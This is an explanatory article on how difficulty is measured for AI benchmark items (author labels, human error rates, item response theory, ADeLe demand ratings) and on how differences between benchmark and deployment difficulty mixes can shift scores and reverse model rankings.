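The quickest way to rate an item's difficulty is to ask the person who wrote it. This takes almost no effort and works before anyone has attempted the item, but the writer may be wrong. NIST found only a weak link between the writers' labels on GPQA-Diamond and the questions' difficulty for 22 language models. The writers labeled questions as hard undergraduate, hard graduate, or expert level, but the median question in each group was about equally difficult for the models. Subject seems to have been a better guide, since chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions.

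NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the question writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. The labels also have less variation to predict because GPQA-Diamond contains only questions that experts could answer and most non-experts could not.

Human error rates replace the writer's opinion with evidence, but measuring them requires recruiting enough people to attempt every item. The measured difficulty also depends on who those people are. On the same 50 RadLE cases, specialists lost 17% of the available marks and trainees lost 55%.

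Human error rates appear to be only a partial guide to which tasks are hard for models. *HUME* (2025) compares people with nine language models on 19 combinations of task and language. The correlation between the difficulty rankings for people and for models was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For individual models it ranged from 0.30 to 0.57. These figures are rough because they come from only 19 combinations.

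Models may agree with one another more than they agree with people about which tasks are hard. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.457 between models on which word puzzles were hard, higher than the correlation between any one model and human solvers. The two comparisons used data at different levels of detail, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

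*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short written answers, found no reliable link between how much human markers disagreed on a question and how badly models did on it. Human markers tend to disagree when the marking guide is vague, whereas models often have trouble with children's spelling. Disagreement between markers is a different measure from an error rate, but it would have been little use for predicting a model's performance.

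Asking a language model to estimate how hard people will find an item is cheaper than testing people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates were closer to one another than to students' actual results, and that larger models were not reliably better. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that their estimates are accurate.

Evaluators of AI agents also often measure difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. This requires timings, or at least good estimates, from people who know the work. Longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. If a model gets 95% of simple additions right and its errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right only 60% of the time, even though no single addition is harder. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) calls this "amalgamation"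 and warns that it makes a model's reasoning look worse than it is. But 60% is still the relevant figure for a user who needs all ten sums to be right.

Some short tasks are hard too. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, a benchmark from Meta, give the example of a letter dated October 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead. The model is asked which building hosted the meeting described in the letter. The meeting probably never took place, because the United States didn't introduce ZIP codes until 1963. The answer takes few steps, but the model has to detect the inconsistency and point it out instead of naming a building.

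### Failure rates across models

We can also measure difficulty for AI directly, as the share of models that fail an item. This needs only a table of results, which evaluators often already have. But a high failure rate may mean that the item is faulty rather than hard. Stanford University (2025) describes a benchmark question whose correct answer was "$5", where the grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". To find such faults, Koyejo and Truong looked for questions that unusually many models failed, and had a language model review them before passing them to people. After one benchmark was revised, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place.

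Faulty benchmark items distort the forecast for a harder mix of tasks. The model from the first section gets 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones right. If one in ten hard items has a wrong answer key, its measured accuracy on hard items falls to about 50%, and the forecast for the deployment with 60% hard tasks falls from 71% to about 68%, even though the model is no worse.

A failure rate also depends on which models attempted the item. If half of a group of weak models fail it, strong models may still solve it easily. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a measure of difficulty should account for how capable the failing models are, and they use item response theory to do so.

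### Item response theory

Item response theory is a statistical model that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items together, from a table of right and wrong answers. Psychologists developed it for human exams. Its simplest version has one parameter for each item, the difficulty:

**P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))**

Here exp is the exponential function. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of solving an item of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of solving it. A model's accuracy curve plots its chance of success against difficulty.

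Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer starts with guesses and uses the formula to calculate how probable the observed results would be if those guesses were right. If a model solved more items than the formula predicts, the computer raises its estimate of the model's ability. If more models failed an item than the formula predicts, it raises its estimate of the item's difficulty. It repeats this until no change makes the observed results more probable. At that point, the predicted number of correct answers matches the actual number for every model and every item.

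Difficulty estimates based on models' results are most useful when the models differ widely in ability. To estimate difficulty for 25 benchmarks, Sun and colleagues mostly used 12 models from across a public ranking, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and gave each model up to 32 attempts per item. They repeated the analysis with one model left out at a time and concluded that 12 models were enough for stable estimates.

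If every model attempts every item, the one-parameter model ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates. It is more useful than failure rates when different models attempt different items. Suppose half of a group of models with ability −1 fail one item, and half of a group with ability 2 fail another. Both items have a failure rate of 50%, but their difficulties are −1 and 2.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so the predicted chances of success, unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero, such as the average ability of the models tested. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and an item has a difficulty of 1. If two models with abilities of 2 and 3 join the group, the average rises to 1. Moving the zero to the new average changes the same item's difficulty from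 1 to 0.

A shift like that is harmless if everyone uses the same scale. A more serious problem is that different tasks may be hard for new models, which would also change the order of the items by difficulty. Zhou and colleagues note that statistical analyses of language models have identified different underlying abilities within months, as new models were added to the data.

The scale also fails when models become too good for the items. If every model solves an item, the results show only that it is easy even for the weakest model, and its best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists a top score of 95.45% on 1 September 2026, and the company has stopped running the benchmark on new models. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the top model missed about nine. Results from models at that level give little information about which of the other questions are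 harder.

A second parameter, discrimination, allows for items that separate strong and weak models more or less sharply. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the formula:

**P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))**

With this version, two models may disagree about which of two items is harder:

| Item | Weak model (ability −2) | Strong model (ability 2) |
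|---|---|---|
| A: difficulty 0, discrimination 2 | 2% | 98% |
| B: difficulty 0.5, discrimination 0.5 | 22% | 68% |

The weak model does worse on item A and the strong model does worse on item B. Researchers can use such patterns to find faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), the paper behind Stanford's search for such questions, uses item response theory among other methods to flag questions whose results don't fit the rest.

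Item response theory also works for open-ended answers if the statistical model accounts for differences between graders. Most of GIM's 820 problems have several marking criteria, so an answer can earn partial credit. Patel and colleagues estimated difficulty and discrimination from the results of 53 configurations, graded by five AI judges. Most configurations were a model with a particular setting for how long it reasons. Some judges were up to 8.2 percentage points more generous than others, so the statistical model includes a term for each judge's leniency. Difficulty estimates from different judges had an average correlation of 0.91.

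The difficulty of users' tasks is also hard to measure, because usually no set of models has attempted them. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes a way to predict a question's difficulty from its text, which the researchers tested with 172 language models and 22 benchmarks. With this method, evaluators can place new questions on the difficulty scale with much less testing, but the scale still comes from the models that attempted the old questions.

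### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues took another approach with ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a system that rates what each item requires. It has 18 scales, each running from 0, where the item doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two are volume, which is based on the time a competent person needs, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

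A question about what someone falsely believes might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for working with numbers. Written instructions define each level with examples, and the language model GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and settled on joint ratings. GPT-4o's ratings were close to these, with an average agreement score of 0.86 out of 1.

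Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and drew an accuracy curve for each model on each scale. For each level of a scale, they used only items on which no other demand was higher. A model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. For knowledge of the natural sciences, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and got 62% of about 3,800 items right. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the 699 hardest items 500 times each would lower its overall accuracy to below 40%. Its accuracy at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability. Other models' results don't enter the calculation of ability, so a new model cannot shift the scale.

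The ratings also help predict whether a model will succeed on a particular item. For each of the 15 models, the researchers trained a simple program to predict success from the item's 18 demand levels and its guessability. They evaluated the predictions using AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average accuracy for every item. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

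| Items to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks absent from the training data | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Benchmarks absent from the training data | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A language model that learned to predict success from the full text of each question did as well as the program that used the ratings when tasks were familiar (0.84), but slightly worse when they were new (0.79). The language model took 300 hours of computing for each model studied, while the program took four seconds.

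A forecast of a deployment's overall success rate is an average of predicted probabilities, so it depends more on calibration than on AUROC. A calibration error of 4 percentage points on unfamiliar benchmarks would be good enough for many decisions. But that figure is an average over many models and benchmarks, and the error in any one deployment could be larger.

The predictions got worse on new benchmarks mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AUROC for these models fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard items and gaps in the combinations of demands that the 20 benchmarks cover. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, which is now well behind the best models. All the items were text, and few required an agent to act. The results show that rated demands can predict success on unfamiliar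 tests, but not how well they would do so for current agents.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* article describes the predictions for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on new tasks as about 88% accurate. This figure seems to be the AUROC, which is not the percentage of predictions that were right. On familiar tasks, the AUROC was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B. On unfamiliar tasks, it was 0.85 and 0.84.

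Zhou and colleagues also describe benchmarks in terms of sensitivity and specificity, though not in the medical sense. A benchmark is sensitive if it covers a wide range of levels of the ability it is supposed to measure, and specific if it requires little of any other ability. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, is not sensitive enough because its items have a narrow range of difficulty. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning is not specific because it also requires many other abilities.

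The choice between item response theory and rated demands depends on whether one trusts results or descriptions more. Item response theory bases difficulty on what models fail, including failures for reasons nobody anticipated, but its estimates can become outdated with the next generation of models. As the *ADELE technical blog* explains, ADeLe defines the abilities in advance, which keeps the scales stable and makes it possible to rate a task that no model has attempted. However, the ratings will miss failures caused by something the scales leave out.

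### Whether one number is enough

Both a writer's label and the one-parameter formula give each item a single difficulty. Zhou and colleagues use an example to show how this can hide a gap in one ability. A system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability (2.25) exceeds the average demand (1.25), so comparing averages would lead us to expect success. But the system will probably fail, because the task needs level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2.

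Real models can be just as uneven. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports their scores on an adapted human IQ test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored at the 99.9th percentile of people for verbal comprehension and at the 10th for visual puzzles and similar tasks. Every other model in the comparison scored below the 1st percentile on the visual part. These models are old and the gap may have changed a great deal, but a scale based on human error rates would have rated some of those visual tasks as easy.

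On some items, models with more ability score lower. WMDP is a benchmark of dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model does well by refusing or failing to provide that knowledge. The research institute Ai2 analysed it with a version of item response theory that allows for several abilities, and found that models with stronger general reasoning scored lower.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe tasks that a system can fail by having either too much or too little of a tendency, such as caution. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is the best choice because it is worth $15 on average, but an overly cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Moderately cautious systems are the most likely to succeed, so a formula in which success always rises with one trait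 cannot describe these tasks. The researchers instead use a formula that multiplies a rising curve by a falling one.

A single number can still be adequate within one benchmark. When Patel and colleagues estimated ability separately for different categories of GIM problems, most models' estimates were close to their overall ability, and the ranking was usually the same. They attribute this to each problem combining several kinds of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their measures predicted success about as well as all 19.

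The forecast in the first section depends on a model having the same accuracy at each difficulty level in use as in the benchmark, which may not hold when difficulty is measured by a single number. Suppose an evaluator uses human error rates to rate difficulty, and a model gets 95% of the easy text questions right but only 30% of the easy visual puzzles. If the benchmark's easy tasks are 90% text and 10% visual, the model's accuracy on them is 88.5%. If users' easy tasks are half text and half visual, it is 62.5%. The benchmark then overstates accuracy on users' easy tasks by 26 points, even if the mix of difficulty levels is the same in both.

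The evaluator could avoid this error by sorting the items by type as well as difficulty, or by using several demand scales. But each extra scale divides the items into smaller groups. Three scales of five levels each give 125 combinations, so a benchmark of 500 items would average four items per combination.

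## How a change of mix alters scores and rankings

On a continuous difficulty scale, a model's score is the average of its accuracy curve over the benchmark's items, and its expected accuracy in a deployment is the average of the same curve over users' tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, publishes such curves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that difficulty is measured by the time a human expert needs. Each agent attempts over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and METR fits a smooth curve to the results. It reports the task lengths at which the curve passes 50% and 80%, which it calls time horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to a METR statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. If a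 company's tasks were split equally between those two lengths, the curve would predict success on 65% of them, compared with 77% if nine in ten were the shorter kind.

Such a forecast assumes that the curve is the same in deployment as in the test. METR's data on GPT-5 show one way that assumption could fail. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If users' two-hour tasks include a larger share of the kind that GPT-5 always fails, its success rate on them will be below 50%.

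### When a change of mix reverses a ranking

A benchmark can rank models differently from a buyer's real tasks when those tasks are harder, because some models lose accuracy faster than others as difficulty rises. If it overstated every model's accuracy by the same amount, the buyer could still use it to choose the best one. Suppose model A gets 98% of easy items and 40% of hard ones right, and model B gets 90% and 60%. If 90% of the items are easy, model A leads by 92.2% to 87%, but if only half are easy, model B leads by 75% to 69%.

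| Share of hard items | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 40% = 86.4% | 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 60% = 84% | A, by 2.4 points |
| 60% | 0.40 × 98% + 0.60 × 40% = 63.2% | 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 60% = 72% | B, by 8.8 points |

A is 8 points better on easy items and 20 points worse on hard ones. The two models tie when 8 × (share of easy items) equals 20 × (share of hard items), which happens when 8 ÷ 28, or about 29%, of the items are hard. A company whose tasks are 60% hard would therefore choose the worse model if it relied on the benchmark with 20% hard items.

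A change of mix can reverse the ranking of two models only if their accuracy curves cross. If one model is better at every difficulty, it will be ahead under any mix, but the size of its lead can change a lot. For example, if two models each get 95% of easy items right, but one gets 50% of hard items right and the other gets 70%, they are 2 points apart on a benchmark with 10% hard items and 12 points apart in a deployment with 60% hard items. A buyer who saw only the benchmark might think they were about equal and pick the cheaper one.

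The mix of topics affects scores and rankings in the same way. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) point out in *The Flaw of Averages* that questions on biological concepts dominate ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. A model that is good only at the dominant topic can outrank one with broader knowledge.

### Reversals among real models

On the website LMArena, people compare two models' answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports ratings from December 2025 for all prompts and for a set of the hardest prompts from expert users. Grok 4.1 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on all prompts, at 1465 to 1460, but far behind on expert prompts, at 1440 to 1545. On the usual scale for such ratings, Grok would win about 51% of votes against Claude on all prompts and 35% on expert ones. The ratings measure preferences rather than success rates, and LMArena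 thinks that experts also have higher standards, so the judges changed along with the difficulty.

METR's time horizons seemed to show another crossing. The estimated 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, well below the 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, but Codex-Max had the longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes against 27. If both curves are logistic in the logarithm of task time, they cross at about 46 minutes, so Codex-Max would be better on shorter tasks and Opus on longer ones.

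The evidence for this crossing is weak. The 95% confidence intervals for the two 50% horizons overlap: 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours for Opus, and 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for Codex-Max. Wikipedia's *METR* lists 80% horizons of 42 minutes for Opus and 41 for Codex-Max on METR's later, larger set of tasks, so the lead at that level disappeared. A curve that only falls with task length also cannot describe a pattern noted by a commenter on the post about Opus: the model solved about half of the 4-to-16-hour tasks but only a quarter of the 2-to-4-hour ones, most of which were about cybersecurity.

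Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, sorted the items of two older language benchmarks by difficulty and divided each benchmark into ten test sets. On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the scores of 125 models typically had a standard deviation of 12.5 points across the ten sets, compared with 1.2 points across random sets of the same size. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 21.0 and 1.0. The distribution of the items also significantly affected the models' ranking. The standard deviations across the sorted sets are closer to upper limits than to typical effects, because few deployments would differ from a benchmark as much as its easiest tenth differs from its hardest.

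The risk of a reversal also varies between benchmarks. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, recalculated scores with 100,000 random sets of weights. On ANLI, also a test of whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half of cases. On CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles, reversals occurred in less than 0.01% of cases. Because the weights were random, these rates indicate how fragile a ranking is but don't estimate how often a real deployment would reverse it.

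When two models are nearly tied, their order can change even if the difficulty mix doesn't. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for items that unusually favoured one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, after allowing for ability. They kept the half of each benchmark where this effect was weakest and weighted it to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order. But among pairs originally within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when random halves with the same mix were used. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the two rates were 34% and 35%. Matching a benchmark's difficulty to that of users' tasks is therefore not enough to establish which of two nearly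 tied models is better.

### A limit on how much the gap can change

Sun and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a difference in mix can change the gap between two models. The limit uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that items must move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into another. Suppose a benchmark has four items with difficulties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the target mix has tasks at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Matching them in order gives moves of 0.025, 0.175, 0.325 and 0.475, so the Wasserstein distance is their average, 0.25.

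The theorem is

**Change in the gap between two models ≤ L × Wasserstein distance**

L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two accuracy curves changes along the scale. Moving an item therefore changes the gap on that item by at most L times the distance moved. Averaging over the items gives the theorem.

For models A and B, suppose easy items sit at 0 on the difficulty scale and hard items at 1, and A's lead changes steadily from 8 points to −20 points between them, so L is 28 points. Raising the share of hard items from 20% to 60% moves 40% of the items across the whole scale, a Wasserstein distance of 0.4, so the gap can change by at most 28 × 0.4 = 11.2 points. It changes by exactly that much, from A leading by 2.4 points to B leading by 8.8.

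The ranking cannot reverse if the gap in the deployment is larger than L times the distance between the benchmark and the deployment. Sun and colleagues state the condition this way, but it also works with the gap on the benchmark, which a buyer can see. If 25% of the deployment's tasks were hard, compared with 20% of the benchmark's, the distance would be 0.05 and A's lead could shrink by at most 1.4 points. A leads by 2.4 points on the benchmark, so it would still be ahead in the deployment.

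In practice, L is usually unknown. Estimating it requires both models' accuracy curves, and anyone who has those curves and the target mix can calculate the gap directly. Sun and colleagues don't estimate L for real pairs of models. The limit can also be too loose to help. If the gap between two models changes by 50 points within a tenth of the scale, L is 500, and the limit allows a change of 18 points at a distance of only 0.036.

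Scores also vary by chance, which adds a second term to the limit. For 500 items and 95% confidence, this term is about 12 points with one attempt per item and 2 points with 32 attempts.

Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with the one-parameter version of item response theory, in which the model with the higher ability has the better chance on every item. The formula's curves of success against difficulty never cross, so if it described models perfectly, no change in the difficulty mix could reverse a ranking. But real results depart from the formula. When Sun and colleagues compared models on single items, the model with the lower overall success rate did better 4% of the time on AIME24, a mathematics competition, and 26% of the time on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Some of these cases will be due to chance or to differences between topics, so they don't prove that the curves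 cross as difficulty increases.

### Results for 25 benchmarks

Of the 25 benchmarks Sun and colleagues studied, 10 had a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.10 from an even spread of difficulty. The table shows this distance for six of the 25, along with the widest stretch of the difficulty scale that contains no items for each.

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from an even spread | Widest gap between items |
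|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 0.157 | 0.042 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 |

The distance is largest, about 0.5, when almost every item is at one end of the scale, and ScienceQA's distance is more than a third of that. For a pair of models with an L of 28 points, like A and B, switching from ScienceQA's mix to an even spread could change the gap by up to 5 points. Switching from CORE-Bench Hard's mix could change it by up to 1 point.

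Uncertainty in the difficulty estimates gives the distances a standard deviation of about 0.011, small enough that ScienceQA and CORE-Bench Hard clearly differ. The count of 10 is less certain, because one set of logic puzzles missed the 0.10 threshold by only 0.001. The distance also doesn't show whether a benchmark leans toward easy or hard items. A benchmark with items only in the easier half of the scale and one with items only in the harder half would both be 0.25 from an even spread, although they would misstate performance in opposite directions.

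### Coverage gaps

A benchmark can also miss progress. If a model improves only on tasks at difficulty levels where the benchmark has no items, its expected score stays the same. Sun and colleagues call a range of difficulty without items a coverage gap. On AIME24, the widest gap spans 18% of the difficulty scale, and the five widest together span half of it. Developers often use this benchmark to monitor training, so they might abandon a promising run because its score hadn't moved.

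Repeating a benchmark doesn't help to detect an improvement that lies entirely inside a gap between items. Sun and colleagues prove that this can happen when the improvement is no wider than the largest gap, and that no statistical test on the benchmark can then detect the improvement more often than it raises false alarms. A wider improvement must include at least one item, so enough repeated attempts will eventually reveal it. Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10. Most of the eight had few items, but HumanEval has 164 items and a gap of 0.165.

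This is a worst case, in which the improvement stops abruptly at the edges of the gap. The theorem about rankings assumes that differences between accuracy curves change gradually. If the difference between a model's curves before and after training also changes gradually, a large improvement inside a gap will usually extend to the items on either side, and the score will rise a little.

According to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, if a benchmark has many tasks of similar difficulty, a 10-point gain early on can represent a different amount of progress from a 10-point gain later. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark of 1,000 questions can distinguish very similar models if all the questions are about as hard as those models can manage. If the questions instead span a wide range of difficulty, the benchmark covers more models but has few questions at each level.

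To fill the gaps, Sun and colleagues developed BenchFill, which uses a language model to rewrite existing items so that their difficulty falls in the middle of a gap. The 12 models used for the original estimates attempt each new item, which places it on the same scale. The next round of rewriting starts from the items closest to that target, and human experts check the final items. On eight benchmarks, adding three items reduced the combined width of the three widest gaps by 33% on average, close to the 35% that perfectly placed items would achieve. A simpler rewriting method with the same budget achieved 18%.

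They also tested whether adding an item can reveal a model's progress. For each of three AIME competitions, they trained a model to improve around a gap in that competition. None of the three models gained significantly on the original 30 items. With one BenchFill item added, all three gains were significant, at 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points.

Nearly all of that gain came from the added items. On AIME24, for example, the average gain was 0.104 points over 30 items and 2.419 points over 31, so the success rate on the new item rose by 72 points. The same calculation gives 84 points for AIME25 and 100 for AIME26, where the model went from failing every attempt at the new item to passing every one. This confirms that a benchmark can miss a very narrow improvement. But one item can't show whether the model got better at a whole range of problems or just learned to solve that item and others much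 like it.

### Whether an even spread is a sensible default

All 25 distances use an even spread of difficulty as the reference, not a real deployment. Sun and colleagues defend this default with a worst-case argument. Suppose model A leads model B by 5 points on average over the whole difficulty scale, but we don't know where on the scale the lead lies. If we give hard tasks extra weight and the lead lies among the easy ones, we will measure less than 5 points. An even spread gives 5 points wherever the lead lies, and Sun and colleagues prove that it is the only mix that does.

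The proof is correct, but its premise builds in a preference for an even spread, because an average "over the whole scale" counts each stretch of the scale equally. If we started with a 5-point lead averaged over some company's mix of tasks, the same reasoning would single out that mix. So the proof shows that an even spread is consistent with treating all difficulties as equally important, but it gives a buyer no reason to do so.

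Whether a benchmark counts as even also depends on how the difficulty scale is spaced. If we squared every difficulty value, the items would stay in the same order and the scale would still run from 0 to 1, but a benchmark that was perfectly even before would now be 0.167 from an even spread, slightly further than MATH-500. Sun and colleagues space their scale with the logistic formula of item response theory, which is a standard choice, but a different formula would space the items differently.

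An experiment by Sun and colleagues offers some practical support for the default. They removed items from each of eight mathematics benchmarks to bring it closer to an even spread, then compared its ranking of the models with the ranking by average score on the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random left it almost unchanged at 0.895. Minerva-Math accounted for more than half of the improvement. Its ranking differed from that of the other benchmarks on the order of 18 of the 66 pairs of models before the change, and about 11 afterwards. Three benchmarks showed no improvement. These results suggest that an uneven mix can distort a ranking, but the experiment compared benchmarks only with other mathematics benchmarks, not with real work.

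### Each benchmark has its own scale

Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty separately for each benchmark, then rescale it so that the easiest item is at 0 and the hardest at 1. An item rated 0.5 on one benchmark may therefore be much harder than an item rated 0.5 on another. A set of primary-school sums and a set of olympiad problems could both be spread perfectly evenly over their own scales, and both would get a distance of 0.

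Three of the 25 benchmarks are sets of logic puzzles in which the solver works out the order of three, five or seven objects from clues. Puzzles with more objects should generally be harder, because three objects have 6 possible orders, five have 120 and seven have 5,040. But the sets' distances from an even spread are 0.090, 0.099 and 0.077 respectively, and a reader can't tell from these figures which set is the hardest.

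Rescaling also gives the easiest and hardest items a lot of influence. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items spread evenly in difficulty, and someone adds one that is twice as far from the easiest item as the previous hardest was. The original 100 then occupy only the lower half of the scale, and the distance from an even spread rises from almost 0 to about 0.24. Yet the original items are no harder or easier than before, and a model's score can change by at most 1 point.

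*The Measure of All Measures* proposes a measure of a whole benchmark's difficulty, which would supply some of the missing information. It also proposes measures of how well a benchmark separates models and how diverse it is. But a buyer who wants to use the theorem about rankings also needs users' tasks to be on the benchmark's difficulty scale, because the Wasserstein distance to a deployment has no meaning otherwise. BenchFill's method for new items could place users' tasks on that scale by having the same 12 models attempt a sample of them. This would only work for tasks with checkable answers, and some of those tasks may be easier or harder than anything in the benchmark.

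## Why benchmarks and real use end up with different mixes

Benchmark designers usually choose items that are easy to score and that separate strong models from weak ones, rather than sampling users' tasks at random. Users choose tasks that they want done and expect the model to handle. These criteria shift the difficulty mix, but not all in the same direction, so a benchmark can end up harder or easier than the work people do with the model.

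### How authors choose items

Many benchmarks start from exam and contest questions because these have agreed answers. MMLU, for years the standard test of language models' knowledge, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. Such questions are usually short and self-contained. A benchmark made of them is harder than everyday use because it leaves out trivial requests, such as rewording an email, but easier than some professional use because it also leaves out projects that take a week.

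Benchmark authors then drop ambiguous items. For *MMLU-Pro*, a harder successor to MMLU, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had experts discard questions that lacked necessary information, required an image or, like proofs, did not suit multiple choice. Unanswerable questions can't be scored fairly. But users often leave out information too, and a good assistant has to notice the gap and ask, so a benchmark without such cases is easier than real use.

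Benchmark developers make tests harder by removing questions that models already solve, because a test on which all the best models score about the same cannot rank them. By 2024, several leading models had scored 86% to 87% on MMLU. Wang and colleagues had eight small language models answer all 13,937 MMLU questions and removed the 5,886 (42%) that more than four of them got right. They then added science and mathematics questions from other sources and increased the number of answer options from four to as many as ten.

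GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, and its lead over GPT-4-Turbo grew from 2.2 points to 8.9, so the scores spread out. The filter explains only part of the fall in accuracy, because MMLU-Pro also added hard questions, and its extra answer options made guessing less successful. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70% with four options and 64% with ten.

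The filter also changed the mix of subjects. It removed 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions, and mathematics rose from 7.6% to 11.1% of the total before any new questions were added.

Newer benchmarks can apply a much stronger filter. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions published in 2025, the organisers tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected any the models could answer. OpenAI's safety tests similarly draw on conversations that its earlier models handled badly.

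Removing the tasks that an existing model solves can greatly increase a benchmark's share of hard tasks. Suppose a pool of 1,000 tasks is 80% easy and 20% hard, and the model gets 95% of the easy tasks and 55% of the hard ones right. Removing the tasks it solves leaves 40 easy and 90 hard tasks, so the share of hard tasks rises from 20% to 69%. A second model with the same accuracy at each level, but whose errors are independent of the first model's, would score 67% on the remaining tasks, compared with 87% on the original pool. The first model would score 0% if it repeated its answers. Real models tend to share some of their errors, so a new model of the same ability would probably score between 0% and 67%.

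### How users choose tasks

People learn what a system is good at and stop asking for the rest. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, point out that if users avoid tasks they expect to fail, the success rate in use will overstate what the model could do across all the tasks they might have brought. (Anthropic is the company that develops the Claude models.)

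Users also split long tasks into short ones, so the model receives the same work as several easy tasks instead of one hard one. As an earlier example showed, a model that gets 95% of simple steps right will complete ten in a row only 60% of the time. If the user checks each step and asks again once when it is wrong, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and all ten succeed 98% of the time. This assumes that the user notices every error and that the second attempt is independent of the first.

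How people divide the work affects how hard the model's tasks are. The mix is easier if people keep the hard tasks for themselves, and harder if they use simpler software for routine requests and pass the rest to the model.

Medical referral works like the second arrangement. Family doctors can settle the clear cases themselves, which may be why tests did worse in the referred patients that Rutjes and colleagues studied. AI is often used the other way around, with the model handling the routine cases and a human expert handling the difficult ones.

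Something like referral also happens between models. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report, *Learning curves*, that paying users of its chat service, Claude.ai, chose Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. For every additional $10 in the hourly wage for a type of work, the share going to Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Wages are a crude measure of difficulty, but if better-paid work is also harder for models, comparing models by their success rates in use would be unfair to Opus.

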